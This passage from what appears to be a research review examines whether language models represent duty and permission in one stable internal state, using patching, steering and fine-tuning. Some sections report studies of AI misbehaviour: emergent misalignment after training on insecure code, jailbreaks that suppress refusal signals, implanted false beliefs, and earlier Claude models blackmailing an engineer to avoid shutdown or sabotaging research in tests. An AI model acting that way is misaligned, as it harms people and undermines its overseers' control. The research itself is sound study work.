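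Across the 14 models, the actual ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals fall between 0.80 and 1.25, the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful difference. Without the word, the ten heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads, so they don't depend on it. These results fit the explanation that the heads serve judgments by any norm. However, without "morally" the heads matter just as much for phrases about good or bad luck, which involve no norm.

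The result is more certain for the group than for individual models. Only 8 of the 14 models had a confidence interval entirely within the margin with the cue, and 5 did without it. But no model's interval was entirely above the margin, as it would be if its heads clearly favoured moral content.

### Removing the ten heads

The researchers then removed all ten heads at once and measured how much of each model's preference for the better version disappeared. The table gives the median loss across the 14 models. The rows use different measures of preference, so comparing columns is safer than comparing rows.

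| What the model had to complete | Moral pairs | Normative pairs |
|---|---|---|
| "... is morally", after the two opening sentences | 23% | 28% |
| "... is", after the two opening sentences | 18% | 21% |
| "... is", with nothing before the phrase | 24% | 22% |
| "... is socially" | 37% | 35% |
| The answer to "Is the following good or bad?" | 30% | 35% |
| "I choose Option", after both versions of the phrase | 24% | 21% |

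The researchers also tested 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, half acceptable ("I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") and half unacceptable ("I smothered the crying baby in my arms"). Removing the ten heads cut the difference in score between the two groups by 37 to 39%, while removing ten random heads cut it by only 1 to 3%. This is the most convincing result in the study, because the researchers hadn't written these scenarios or used them to choose the heads.

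The evidence is weaker for the choice between two options, which matters most for the question of a stable normative model because the answer is a letter and not an evaluative word. Removing the ten heads did more damage than removing every random set in only 6 of the 14 models for moral pairs and 7 for normative ones, and in two instruction-tuned models the preference grew. Local consistency would predict something like this, with separate mechanisms for words of praise and blame and for choices. But the result could also come from the change in task, since the models had to compare two acts instead of judging one. Asking for a letter about a single act would separate the effect of the answer format from that of the comparison.

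### Features that follow a word

Earlier searches had also found *sparse autoencoder features* that seemed related to morality. Liga and colleagues searched 14 sets of these learned directions, from seven of the models, for ones that separated moral from neutral prompts.

Most of these features detected the word "morally". They responded to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" almost as strongly as to a moral phrase. Across the 14 sets, their average activity on descriptive phrases ending in "is morally" was 70 to 99% of their activity on moral ones. Without the word, they were nearly inactive even on moral phrases. They responded about four fifths as strongly to "ethically" as to "morally", and half as strongly to "socially". They hardly responded when "Morally speaking" opened the sentence and the phrase ended in "is".

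The original search missed this because its moral prompts ended in "is morally" while most of its neutral prompts ended in "is typically". Swapping the endings in Llama 3.2 1B exposed the problem:

| Content of the prompt | Ending | Average activity of the "moral" features |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "is morally" | 0.150 |
| Neutral | "is morally" | 0.096 |
| Moral | "is typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral | its own neutral ending | 0.001 |

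The models may still have features for moral content. The autoencoders reconstructed whole prompts fairly well but captured very little of what changed between the two versions of a pair, so they could easily have missed a feature that distinguishes comforting from mocking.

### What is specific to morality

The models track which standard applies. For the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers used a method that estimates, at each layer, which words the model is likely to produce. They used it to find a direction in the model's internal states associated with moral words. Removing this direction, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models. Verdicts on other pairs changed less or not at all.

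Removing a few hundred neurons had a similar effect in four Llama models, lowering the moral preference by 5 to 9%. But when the researchers tested pairs of situations that differ only in who might get hurt, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own, removing the neurons weakened both verdicts about equally. The neurons therefore seem to respond to the kind of situation more than to the moral standard. Overall, the parts of the model specific to morality affect the verdict much less than the shared parts do.

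A shared mechanism that works across several prompts, with or without a cue, is some evidence for a stable internal state and good evidence against a wholly separate mechanism for each wording. But a simple scale of goodness could still produce every result, and the score couldn't reveal a distinction between duty and permission, because its approving words include both "acceptable" and "good".

To test for duty, an investigator could patch between "Returning the borrowed pen" and "Giving away the spare pen". Both acts are mildly good, but only the first is obligatory. The score would compare words like "required" and "optional". If the ten heads also moved this score, they would be doing more than separating good from bad. If only other heads did, the model would have heads that process duty but that Liga and colleagues' score couldn't detect.

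It is also unclear whether larger models work the same way. The pattern holds from 1 to 14 billion parameters, which is encouraging, but the strongest current models are far larger. The researchers also gave the chat versions plain text to complete instead of a conversation, and didn't measure free answers. They acknowledge that they don't yet know what the ten heads compute.

### How patching can mislead

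Liga and colleagues openly describe mistakes in their earlier searches that other researchers could easily repeat. Their first test asked whether each head had a larger raw effect on moral pairs than on control pairs. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads passed, too many for the result to be evidence of specifically moral machinery.

The average head's effect was 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs as on the controls, which were about matters like the weather in Paris and had different endings and answer words. The ratio fell to 1.03 when the controls were prudential and other normative pairs with the same ending and answer words as the moral pairs. Shares remove this general difference in size, but they can't fix every problem with a badly matched control.

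Another mistake is to test components on the pairs used to choose them. Some heads score highly on any set of pairs partly by chance, and a search for the highest scores picks them out. One measure of how specific certain features were to morality fell from 17.85 to 1.92 once the analysis allowed for this. Testing on fresh pairs removes the part of the score due to chance, but heads chosen on moral pairs may still score slightly higher on other moral pairs than on non-moral ones, simply because any two sets of phrases differ.

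The researchers therefore also ran the selection in reverse. When the prompt included "morally", ten heads chosen on half of the new moral pairs had a share 1.04 times as large on the remaining moral pairs as on normative pairs. Ten heads chosen on normative pairs had a share 1.01 times as large on normative pairs as on moral ones, so the heads chosen for morality were hardly more specialised than the others.

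Even a difference in token count can create a false result. In more than a third of the original 73 moral pairs, the two versions had different numbers of tokens, so the copied values went to the wrong positions. An apparent split of head profiles into two types depended entirely, in all 665 cases, on whether the worse version was longer.

### A patch that opens a new path

A patch can also succeed by making a model do something it doesn't normally do. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens when researchers copy only one direction of an internal state. If a and b are the states for two prompts, patching from the first into the second along v gives

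b + (vᵀa − vᵀb)v

Suppose the state has two numbers, with a = (1, 0) for "comforting" and b = (−1, 0) for "mocking". Nothing later in the model uses the first number. Raising the second would change the verdict, but it is 0 for both phrases. So neither number explains why the verdicts differ.

Now suppose the researcher uses v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two. Then vᵀa − vᵀb = √2, and the patched state is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second number rises from 0 to 1, so the verdict changes. The researcher would conclude that v carries the model's moral judgment, although the patch has activated a pathway that was inactive in both original runs.

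Copying the whole state would have revealed the problem, since changing (−1, 0) to (1, 0) has no effect on the verdict. Makelov and colleagues found examples of this illusion in language models, including in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), other researchers dispute how common the illusion is in practice. Liga and colleagues copied the full output of each head, so their main results are less vulnerable to the illusion, but their tests with single directions don't have that protection.

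Full patches can also mislead when components interact. Suppose a verdict changes only when two heads both signal that an act is acceptable. Copying either head alone has no effect, so both look irrelevant. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) proves that an ordinary patching effect includes such interactions, and shows in the small model GPT-2 that they can hide a component or exaggerate its importance. The interactions grow with the distance between the original and copied values, so using short phrases that differ in only a few words should help keep them small. Removing ten heads together can reveal some interactions that single patches miss.

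### Recognising harm and refusing to help

In safety research, too, a model's internal judgment can differ from its reply. Chatbots learn to refuse harmful requests, and earlier researchers had found a direction in hidden states that controls refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a separate direction for harm.

At the last token of the user's request, the hidden states of harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, hidden states clustered by whether the model would refuse. Steering a harmless request in either direction, toward the harmful cluster or toward the refused one, could make the model refuse it, so researchers couldn't distinguish the two directions by refusals alone.

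To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers added a question after the request asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Steering it along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No".

It is less certain that steering towards refusal left the model's judgment unchanged. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly triggering the words models use to refuse. If so, it could produce a "No" even if steering had led the model to judge the request harmful. A better test would have the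 model reply "Safe" or "Unsafe".

Other evidence supports the separation between harm and refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that training a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its internal harm signal. Some *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. A detector based on the harm signal in a Qwen2 model was 75% accurate on jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe prompts. *HARC* (2026) found distinct directions for harm and refusal in five model families, although the two were closely linked in the middle layers and separated most in the late ones.

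A stable normative model would need this kind of structure, in which the judgment of a case doesn't determine the reply. It also shows how a model could represent an act as forbidden and still help with it. But harm isn't the same as being forbidden, as the earlier examples of the snooper who finds nothing and the job that a friend wanted show. The researchers also found that the direction for harm varied more between categories of risk than the direction for refusal did. If the direction for forbiddenness varied between topics in the same way, a model might represent forbiddenness separately for different topics, with no common representation.

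### Steering towards a moral theory

Some researchers have tried to steer a model's moral reasoning as well as its verdicts. *Where Paths Split* describes an internal edit that blocks some of the branches where utilitarian and deontological processing diverge, and reports that this increases reasoning in the chosen framework. Such a result needs to be compared with the change in reasoning in the rival framework, since the edit may increase ethical reasoning of every kind.

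Xu and Sun (*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, 2026) made this comparison in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and another for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector was the difference between a model's hidden states when it was told to use the framework and when it was given a neutral instruction. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how much it used each framework.

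Telling the models which framework to use worked well, raising one score and lowering the other, but adding the vectors didn't. Both scores moved in much the same way whichever vector the researchers added, and the effects of the two vectors differed by at most a few hundredths of a point. Some pairs of vectors produced word-for-word identical answers. Most of these answers matched the unsteered answer in the Qwen model, but nearly all differed from it in the other two models.

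The geometry helps to explain this. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part s plus or minus a difference d:

v(Kantian) = s + d and v(utilitarian) = s − d

If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is 0.88, the squared length of d is (1 − 0.88)/2 = 0.06, so only 6% of each vector's squared length distinguishes it from the other. Xu and Sun found between 5 and 8%. The shared part resembled the effect of asking the model to apply an unnamed ethical framework. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built the same way, shared much less and did move answers in opposite directions. The method can therefore separate two targets when their vectors differ enough.

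The direction d alone did little better at its natural strength, achieving about a tenth of the effect of an instruction. A random direction of the same length as the framework vectors did equally well. At higher strengths, d achieved a quarter to four tenths of that effect before the answers became noticeably worse. The main test used only eight dilemmas, though 24 more gave the same result for the main vectors. The two models that scored answers agreed only weakly about Kantian reasoning. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reaches a compatible conclusion from 13 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each moral system had its own direction, but the directions could substitute for one another in changing the models' answers.

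An investigator who builds a vector for "obligatory" should build one for "optional" in the same way and compare their effects. If both make a model more likely to call an act obligatory, the vectors probably carry a general signal that the prompt is about norms. This check is needed even when a probe decodes accurately, since the probe directions of Xu and colleagues did so but failed to improve ethical answers.

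### A direction for agreeing

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, provide the most relevant evidence that one internal state can affect different answer formats. They asked eight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, whether they supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", sometimes as a choice between A and B and sometimes as a rating from 0 to 9. For each format, they found the direction along which the hidden states varied most. In the middle layers, the two directions were similar, with a correlation above 0.70 in every model.

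In Qwen2.5 14B, steering along the direction from the A/B questions also changed the ratings. Since the ratings use no letters, the direction can't just represent "A". This result would be expected if several formats relied on a shared state. The models tested include one much larger than any in Liga and colleagues' study.

But the same direction affected whether the model called a news headline positive and whether it accepted simple facts. Under pressure to agree that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model supported the false answer by reasoning that "i" comes before "h". Lu and colleagues conclude that the direction combines what is good with what is true. A direction this general could make a model's moral answers consistent without representing duty or permission.

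Asking about both "permitted" and "forbidden" would help show what such a direction does. Suppose an investigator starts with the earlier answers about reading a colleague's private email and steers the model in two ways. The numbers after steering are invented, and stance and pull come from Huang's formulas.

| Condition | "Yes" to "permitted" | "Yes" to "forbidden" | Stance | Pull towards "yes" |
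|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.21 | 0.90 | −0.69 | 0.11 |
| Along a direction for agreement | 0.60 | 0.97 | −0.37 | 0.57 |
| Along a direction for permission | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Steering along a direction for agreement makes "yes" more likely for both questions, so it mainly increases the pull. It also shifts the stance somewhat, because the probability of "yes" to "forbidden" has little room to rise. Steering along a direction for permission should make "yes" more likely for one question and less likely for the other, reversing the stance. A direction for goodness might do the same, and the investigator would still have to check whether steering towards "permitted" leaves the answer to "Is it obligatory?" at "no".

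## Retraining one norm and watching which others change

Steering requires a researcher to find a direction first, and the effect lasts only while she keeps adding it. *Fine-tuning* avoids both limits by training the model further on a small set of examples, which permanently changes its weights. The researcher trains the model to give one new verdict, then asks about related matters that weren't in the examples. If all the answers depend on one internal state, the new verdict and its implications should appear in every format. If the model uses a separate mechanism for each format, the change should be mostly limited to prompts similar to the training examples.

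### Borrowing a neighbour's tools

Suppose a model answers that borrowing a neighbour's tools without asking is forbidden. An investigator trains it to answer "yes" to several hundred versions of the question "Is it permitted?", about drills, ladders and rakes. She mixes in an equal number of unrelated questions whose answer is "no", so that the model can't succeed by always answering "yes".

If the norm has changed, borrowing the drill without asking is no longer forbidden, and someone who has used it and put it back owes no apology. The model should rate the act higher and give fewer warnings to a friend who asks for advice. Other verdicts should stay the same. Keeping the drill is still theft, a borrower who breaks it must still replace it, and borrowing without asking is now optional but still not a duty. The table gives invented probabilities of "yes" for three possible training outcomes.

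| Question | Before training | The norm changed | Only the trained format changed | The model became lax in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is borrowing the drill permitted? (trained) | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Is it forbidden? | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Does the borrower owe an apology? | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Is keeping the drill permitted? | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Is reading a colleague's private email permitted? | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

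The score is the average change in the two answers that should change minus the average change in the two that shouldn't. It is 0.77 − 0.01 = 0.76 if the norm changed, 0.05 − 0 = 0.05 if only answers in the trained format changed, and 0.79 − 0.47 = 0.32 if the model became lax. The first three rows alone don't distinguish the first outcome from the last.

Retraining could also change the model's verdict without changing any norm. The model might learn that neighbours generally don't mind, so borrowing the drill is permitted because the owner has tacitly agreed, and the rule against taking things without consent is unchanged. A follow-up question about a neighbour known to hate lending would distinguish this from a change in the rule. The new verdict may not remove the need for an apology, since on the pluralist view an act can be right and still leave someone with a reason to apologise.

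### What happens with false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with facts in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B and one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. In their most successful method, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

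They then tested whether the claim affected models' work on tasks that involved it only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on the documents used most of the false claims consistently in such tasks. These models also tended to keep asserting the claims when told that their training had included something false, and over four turns of argument with a second model. Models that had only read the claim in their prompt used it too, but often abandoned it when challenged.

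Retraining sometimes changes a model's answers on one task but not another. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model could treat a new norm similarly, telling a friend to take the drill but marking down an essay that defends taking it. Slocum and colleagues found such failures mainly for claims that contradict basic knowledge, so an investigator should retrain a minor norm about tools rather than the prohibition of murder.

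The successes are hard to interpret because each set of documents was based on a description several paragraphs long that included the claim's likely implications. A model that adjusts a bakery's budget may have inferred the effect of hotter ovens, or the training documents may have stated it. For norms, the investigator can reduce this problem by ensuring that no training example mentions apologies, blame or permission in any other format.

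Putting the new norm in the prompt would take less work than retraining, but the change would be less durable. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a compromise, which is to train a model to believe whatever fact appears in a marked part of its prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the beliefs still did not survive several turns of push-back.

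### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known case of narrow training with wide effects, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 requests for programming help in which the assistant's code contained security holes. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the dataset presented it as educational. The second control is more informative because writing faulty code for a class is innocent, unlike slipping it to someone who asked for help. The models therefore seem to have picked up on what the code suggested about its author.

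*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The researchers wrote 6,000 questions for each field and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. When they tested the models on 44 unrelated prompts, only training on wrong answers had caused broad misalignment. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning, which supplied only a score for each answer, had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini.

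Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after the bad training, steered the model with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest of these responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm.

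Wang and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Soligo and colleagues found a shared direction with a simpler method. They subtracted a model's average internal state during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones. Steering an aligned model along this direction made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them behave better. Soligo and colleagues also found other directions for particular kinds of misalignment.

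Later work suggests that such directions come from pretraining text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by steering a single feature. They searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Stronger models may also be more vulnerable. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, says they are in an interview that Qureshi (2026) summarises.

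### A villain can know the rules

These experiments are good evidence that training in one field can act on an internal state that affects conduct in many others, which counts against each kind of conduct having an entirely separate mechanism. But bad advice on car maintenance has no logical connection to robbing banks, so the results match the last column of the table, where retraining one verdict also changes verdicts logically unrelated to it.

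When retraining one norm changes others, the character of a stock villain explains the connection better than any principle does. The essay *a case for model persona research* mentions that models sometimes turn "evil" after fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which break no norm. The training examples fit a certain kind of character, and the model picks up that character's other habits too.

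One of Wang and colleagues' experiments on reversing the damage supports this reading. They took a model misaligned by training on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on either secure code or correct health advice. Malicious answers fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice, but the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code. If a changed norm about code had caused the broad misconduct, it would be odd for the misconduct to largely disappear while more of the insecure coding remained.

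*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) provides another check, using moral dilemmas to test models fine-tuned towards antisocial traits such as Machiavellianism. In some dilemmas duty and consequences both rule out a harmful act, while in others duty forbids it but the consequences favour it.

| | Endorsed harm before | Endorsed harm after | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty and consequences both oppose it | 22.3% | 44.3% | 1.02 |
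| Only duty opposes it | 49.6% | 71.9% | 0.96 |

On average, endorsement rose equally in both rows. If the training had only weakened the models' sense of duty, endorsement should have risen less in the first row, where the bad consequences would still have counted against the act. The pattern looks like a general willingness to do harm, though the models varied widely.

A single scale from good to bad doesn't fit all the evidence either. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but state no more falsehoods, while a sarcasm feature could produce falsehoods. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI compared models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many tests of good behaviour. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is above chance but far lower than we would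 expect if one quantity determined every score.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also showed that training good behaviour in one area can improve it in others. They trained two models identically, except that 5% of one model's training compute went to health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. That model did better on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of whether it cheated on coding tasks. Honesty about medicine and honesty about code might depend on the same norm, so this result fits a stable normative model more easily than the bank robbery example does. However, a more conscientious character would explain the result equally well.

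All these studies mostly measure a model's statements and actions when it has a chance to misbehave. They don't establish whether the bad training changed the model's view of duty, because a model could propose a robbery and still classify robbery as forbidden. To find out, researchers would have to ask the misaligned model whether robbing a bank is permitted and compare its answer with the plan it has just proposed.

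### Advice that carried over, and practice that didn't

Anthropic has tried to make good behaviour spread. In fictional tests, some of its earlier models blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of correcting such behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring the average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

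They first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, in which the assistant always resisted temptation. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to 3% when the assistant's replies also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1% with more such data. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate, broader audits.

Training on advice worked better. In these conversations, the *user* faced a dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm, and the model gave thoughtful guidance. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked about as well on the three tests as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and it also improved the model's audit results. The quality of the advice mattered. Misconduct was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to match its constitution,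 Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have.

A language model with a stable internal model of norms should show this transfer. If it represents blackmail as forbidden to anyone, what it learns while advising a user should also apply when it could blackmail someone itself. The format also changes a lot, from a chat about someone else's problem to a task in which the model acts with tools. However, the advice covered many parts of the constitution and taught a way of reasoning about them, so it's impossible to tell which norm carried over, or whether the model simply took on a more thoughtful character.

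Two other findings support the explanation based on character. Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. Models trained on documents about the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think. An investigator who retrains the norm about borrowing should therefore ask both questions, because the model may have learned only what Claude is supposed to say.

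Such wide transfer may be unusual. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those documents. The effect tended to disappear once the model had also learned to reason at length, and it did not appear in more realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of training on their documents lasted through further reinforcement learning. The two companies used different models and documents, which may explain the disagreement.

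A change to one norm can fail to spread even in a language model with a stable normative model, so not every such failure is evidence for local consistency. The imaginary system described earlier answers rₖ(s(x)), where s(x) is the status of the act and rₖ is the rule for one format. Training it on "Is it permitted?" can produce the new answer by changing s(x), which would change the answers in every format, or by adding an exception for tools to that one rule. Both changes fit the training examples equally well. Training on several formats would make the second option more complicated, since the model would need an exception for each, and the investigator could still test the formats she had left out.

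### Finding a link or building one

Wide transfer has the opposite problem, because the training may have created the connection that the test then detects. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show how easily this can happen. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents said that good things should be affordable, and the other cited a fondness for American culture. Both copies then learned the preferences from identical conversations. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper art and transport, and the second favoured more pro-American political positions.

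This result is encouraging for the retraining test because the researchers knew which connection each model had learned, and training on cheese revealed it. But it also creates a dilemma for anyone retraining a norm. If the examples show only that borrowing tools is permitted, they leave the reason open, and different reasons justify different changes to other norms. If the examples also explain that neighbours have a right to share tools, the model may learn from the explanation that no apology is due.

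Better consistency after training can also be misleading. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) examines models trained on moral arguments that they scored themselves, and describes the result as "decisive but pliable". It distinguishes between verdicts that stay the same when the options are reordered and verdicts that hold up against premises the user supplies. A retrained model could give its new verdict about the drill in every format and still abandon it as soon as someone objected.

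Looking for the connection before training can help an investigator tell whether it already existed. OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment provides stronger evidence of this than most, because steering with the toxic persona feature produced malicious answers even in the original GPT-4o. Training on bad advice had therefore strengthened something already there. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. A shared state for permission should be detectable in the same way, and should start to change before the model's answers about apologies do.

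## An experiment that would decide between the hypotheses

A probe can find information that a model never uses. Patching can shift one kind of answer without showing what happens to the others, and retraining can create the connection that the investigator hoped to detect. An experiment that combines these methods could test more directly whether the model uses one internal state to answer in every format. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on duty and permission, so the design is a proposal and its results are invented.

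### One variable behind every answer

The design uses *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful account of a complicated system. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) want the theory to rule out "just-so" stories, meaning explanations of neural networks that have nothing to do with how the networks work inside. An investigator writes a small explanatory model and matches each of its variables to part of the network's internal state. She then changes a variable in the explanatory model and makes the matching change in the network. If both give the same answer after every such change, the explanatory model is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice, this agreement is a matter of degree.

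For duty and permission, the explanatory model can be the two-step system described earlier, which works out an act's status before it answers in any format. Call the status D. It determines the answers:

| Question | D = obligatory | D = optional | D = forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| May one do it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must one do it? | Yes | No | No |
| May one refrain? | No | Yes | Yes |

The rival explanatory model has a separate variable for each format, so changing the variable for "May one do it?" does not affect answers in the other formats.

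### A worked swap

An *interchange intervention* is activation patching from one prompt, the source, into another, the base. Here the investigator copies only the state that she has matched to D. Suppose the base is a question about reading a colleague's private email and the source is about returning a borrowed pen. The swap should replace "forbidden" with "obligatory":

| Question about the email | Before the swap | After the swap |
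|---|---|---|
| May one do it? | No | Yes |
| Must one do it? | No | Yes |
| May one refrain? | Yes | No |

After the swap, the model should answer that one has a duty to read the colleague's email. The absurdity of this answer makes the test stronger, because the model could hardly have learned it from what people usually write about email. The third question controls for a general push towards "yes", since its answer has to move towards "no".

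The swap might also just copy the source's answer. To rule this out, the investigator can take the source state from the prompt "May one refrain from returning the pen?", which the model is about to answer "no". Copying that "no" into "May one read the email?" would leave the answer as "no", whereas copying the status should change it to "yes".

*Interchange accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the explanatory model predicts. It can be high even if the swaps have no effect. If the three statuses are equally common and the investigator pairs prompts at random, base and source have the same correct answer to a given question in (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9 of cases, so swaps with no effect would score 56%. It is better to count only the swaps that should change the answer, so that swaps with no effect score zero, and to report separately how often the other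 swaps wrongly change it.

### Searching for the state

The investigator doesn't know in advance which part of the hidden state to copy, and it is unlikely to be a single neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows why, using a network of two neurons that answers "yes" only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose the inputs represent whether the colleague consents and whether company policy allows the reading. The network rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is above 1.8.

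| | Inputs (consent, policy) | Neurons | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | No |
| Source | (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | Yes |
| Base with the source's first neuron | | (0.60, 0.94) | 1.54 | No |
| Base with the source's consent, copied after undoing the rotation | (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | Yes |

Replacing the consent value in the base input with the one from the source input should change the model's answer to "yes". Copying only the first neuron fails because each neuron encodes a mix of consent and policy. If the investigator undoes the rotation first, she can copy consent alone.

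*Distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation automatically. It looks for a *subspace*, which is a set of directions in the hidden state, and copies only the part of the state that lies along them. If the columns of U are those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the new hidden state is

h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base)

With one direction, this is the same patch as in Makelov and colleagues' example. The search makes many swaps and adjusts the directions in small steps until the answers match the explanatory model's predictions as often as possible. The network's weights don't change. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes an extension that also learns how many directions to use.

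The search should use only the questions "May one do it?" and "Must one do it?", and only acts on which the model has a firm stance. A probe for deontic status can suggest which layers to try first. The investigator then fixes the directions and tests them on new acts, new topics and three new formats. The first format is the question "May one refrain?" The second is an acceptability rating from 0 to 10, which a swap from "forbidden" to "optional" should move from the lower half of the scale to the upper half. In the third, the model checks a draft of the office rules for mistakes. If the draft lets staff read each other's email, the same swap should stop the model from objecting.

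If the prompt describes the act before asking the question, swapping the act's hidden states can help decide between the hypotheses, because the model may use the swapped states to answer some questions and not others. Probing those states would not help, since they are the same whichever question follows. But the model might work out whether the act is required, permitted or forbidden only after reading the question, so the experiment should test both orders.

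This kind of transfer has a precedent in grammar. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) studied sentences in which a word appears away from its usual place, like "what" in "What did she buy?" According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), alignment search found evidence of a representation shared by seven such constructions in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Common constructions contributed more to it than rare ones, and swaps worked better when both sentences were about living things or both were about objects. A moderate drop in accuracy for an unusual format or a distant topic would therefore be compatible with a shared state.

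The search can also separate two influences on one answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) used it to identify one subspace for the category of the answer and another for the preferred answer within a category. An investigator could also look for a subspace that carries the answer format. Swapping this subspace should turn a "no" about the email into a low rating without changing the verdict.

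### Reading the accuracies

The table shows invented results for three models and includes only swaps that should change the answer. The search used ordinary acts, such as keeping a promise, choosing lunch and stealing a bicycle.

| Test | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May one?" and "Must one?": acts from the search | 96% | 97% | 95% |
| The same questions: new acts and topics | 90% | 88% | 89% |
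| "May one refrain?" (held out) | 83% | 9% | 81% |
| Rating from 0 to 10 (held out) | 78% | 14% | 80% |
| Mistakes in the draft rules (held out) | 71% | 6% | 73% |
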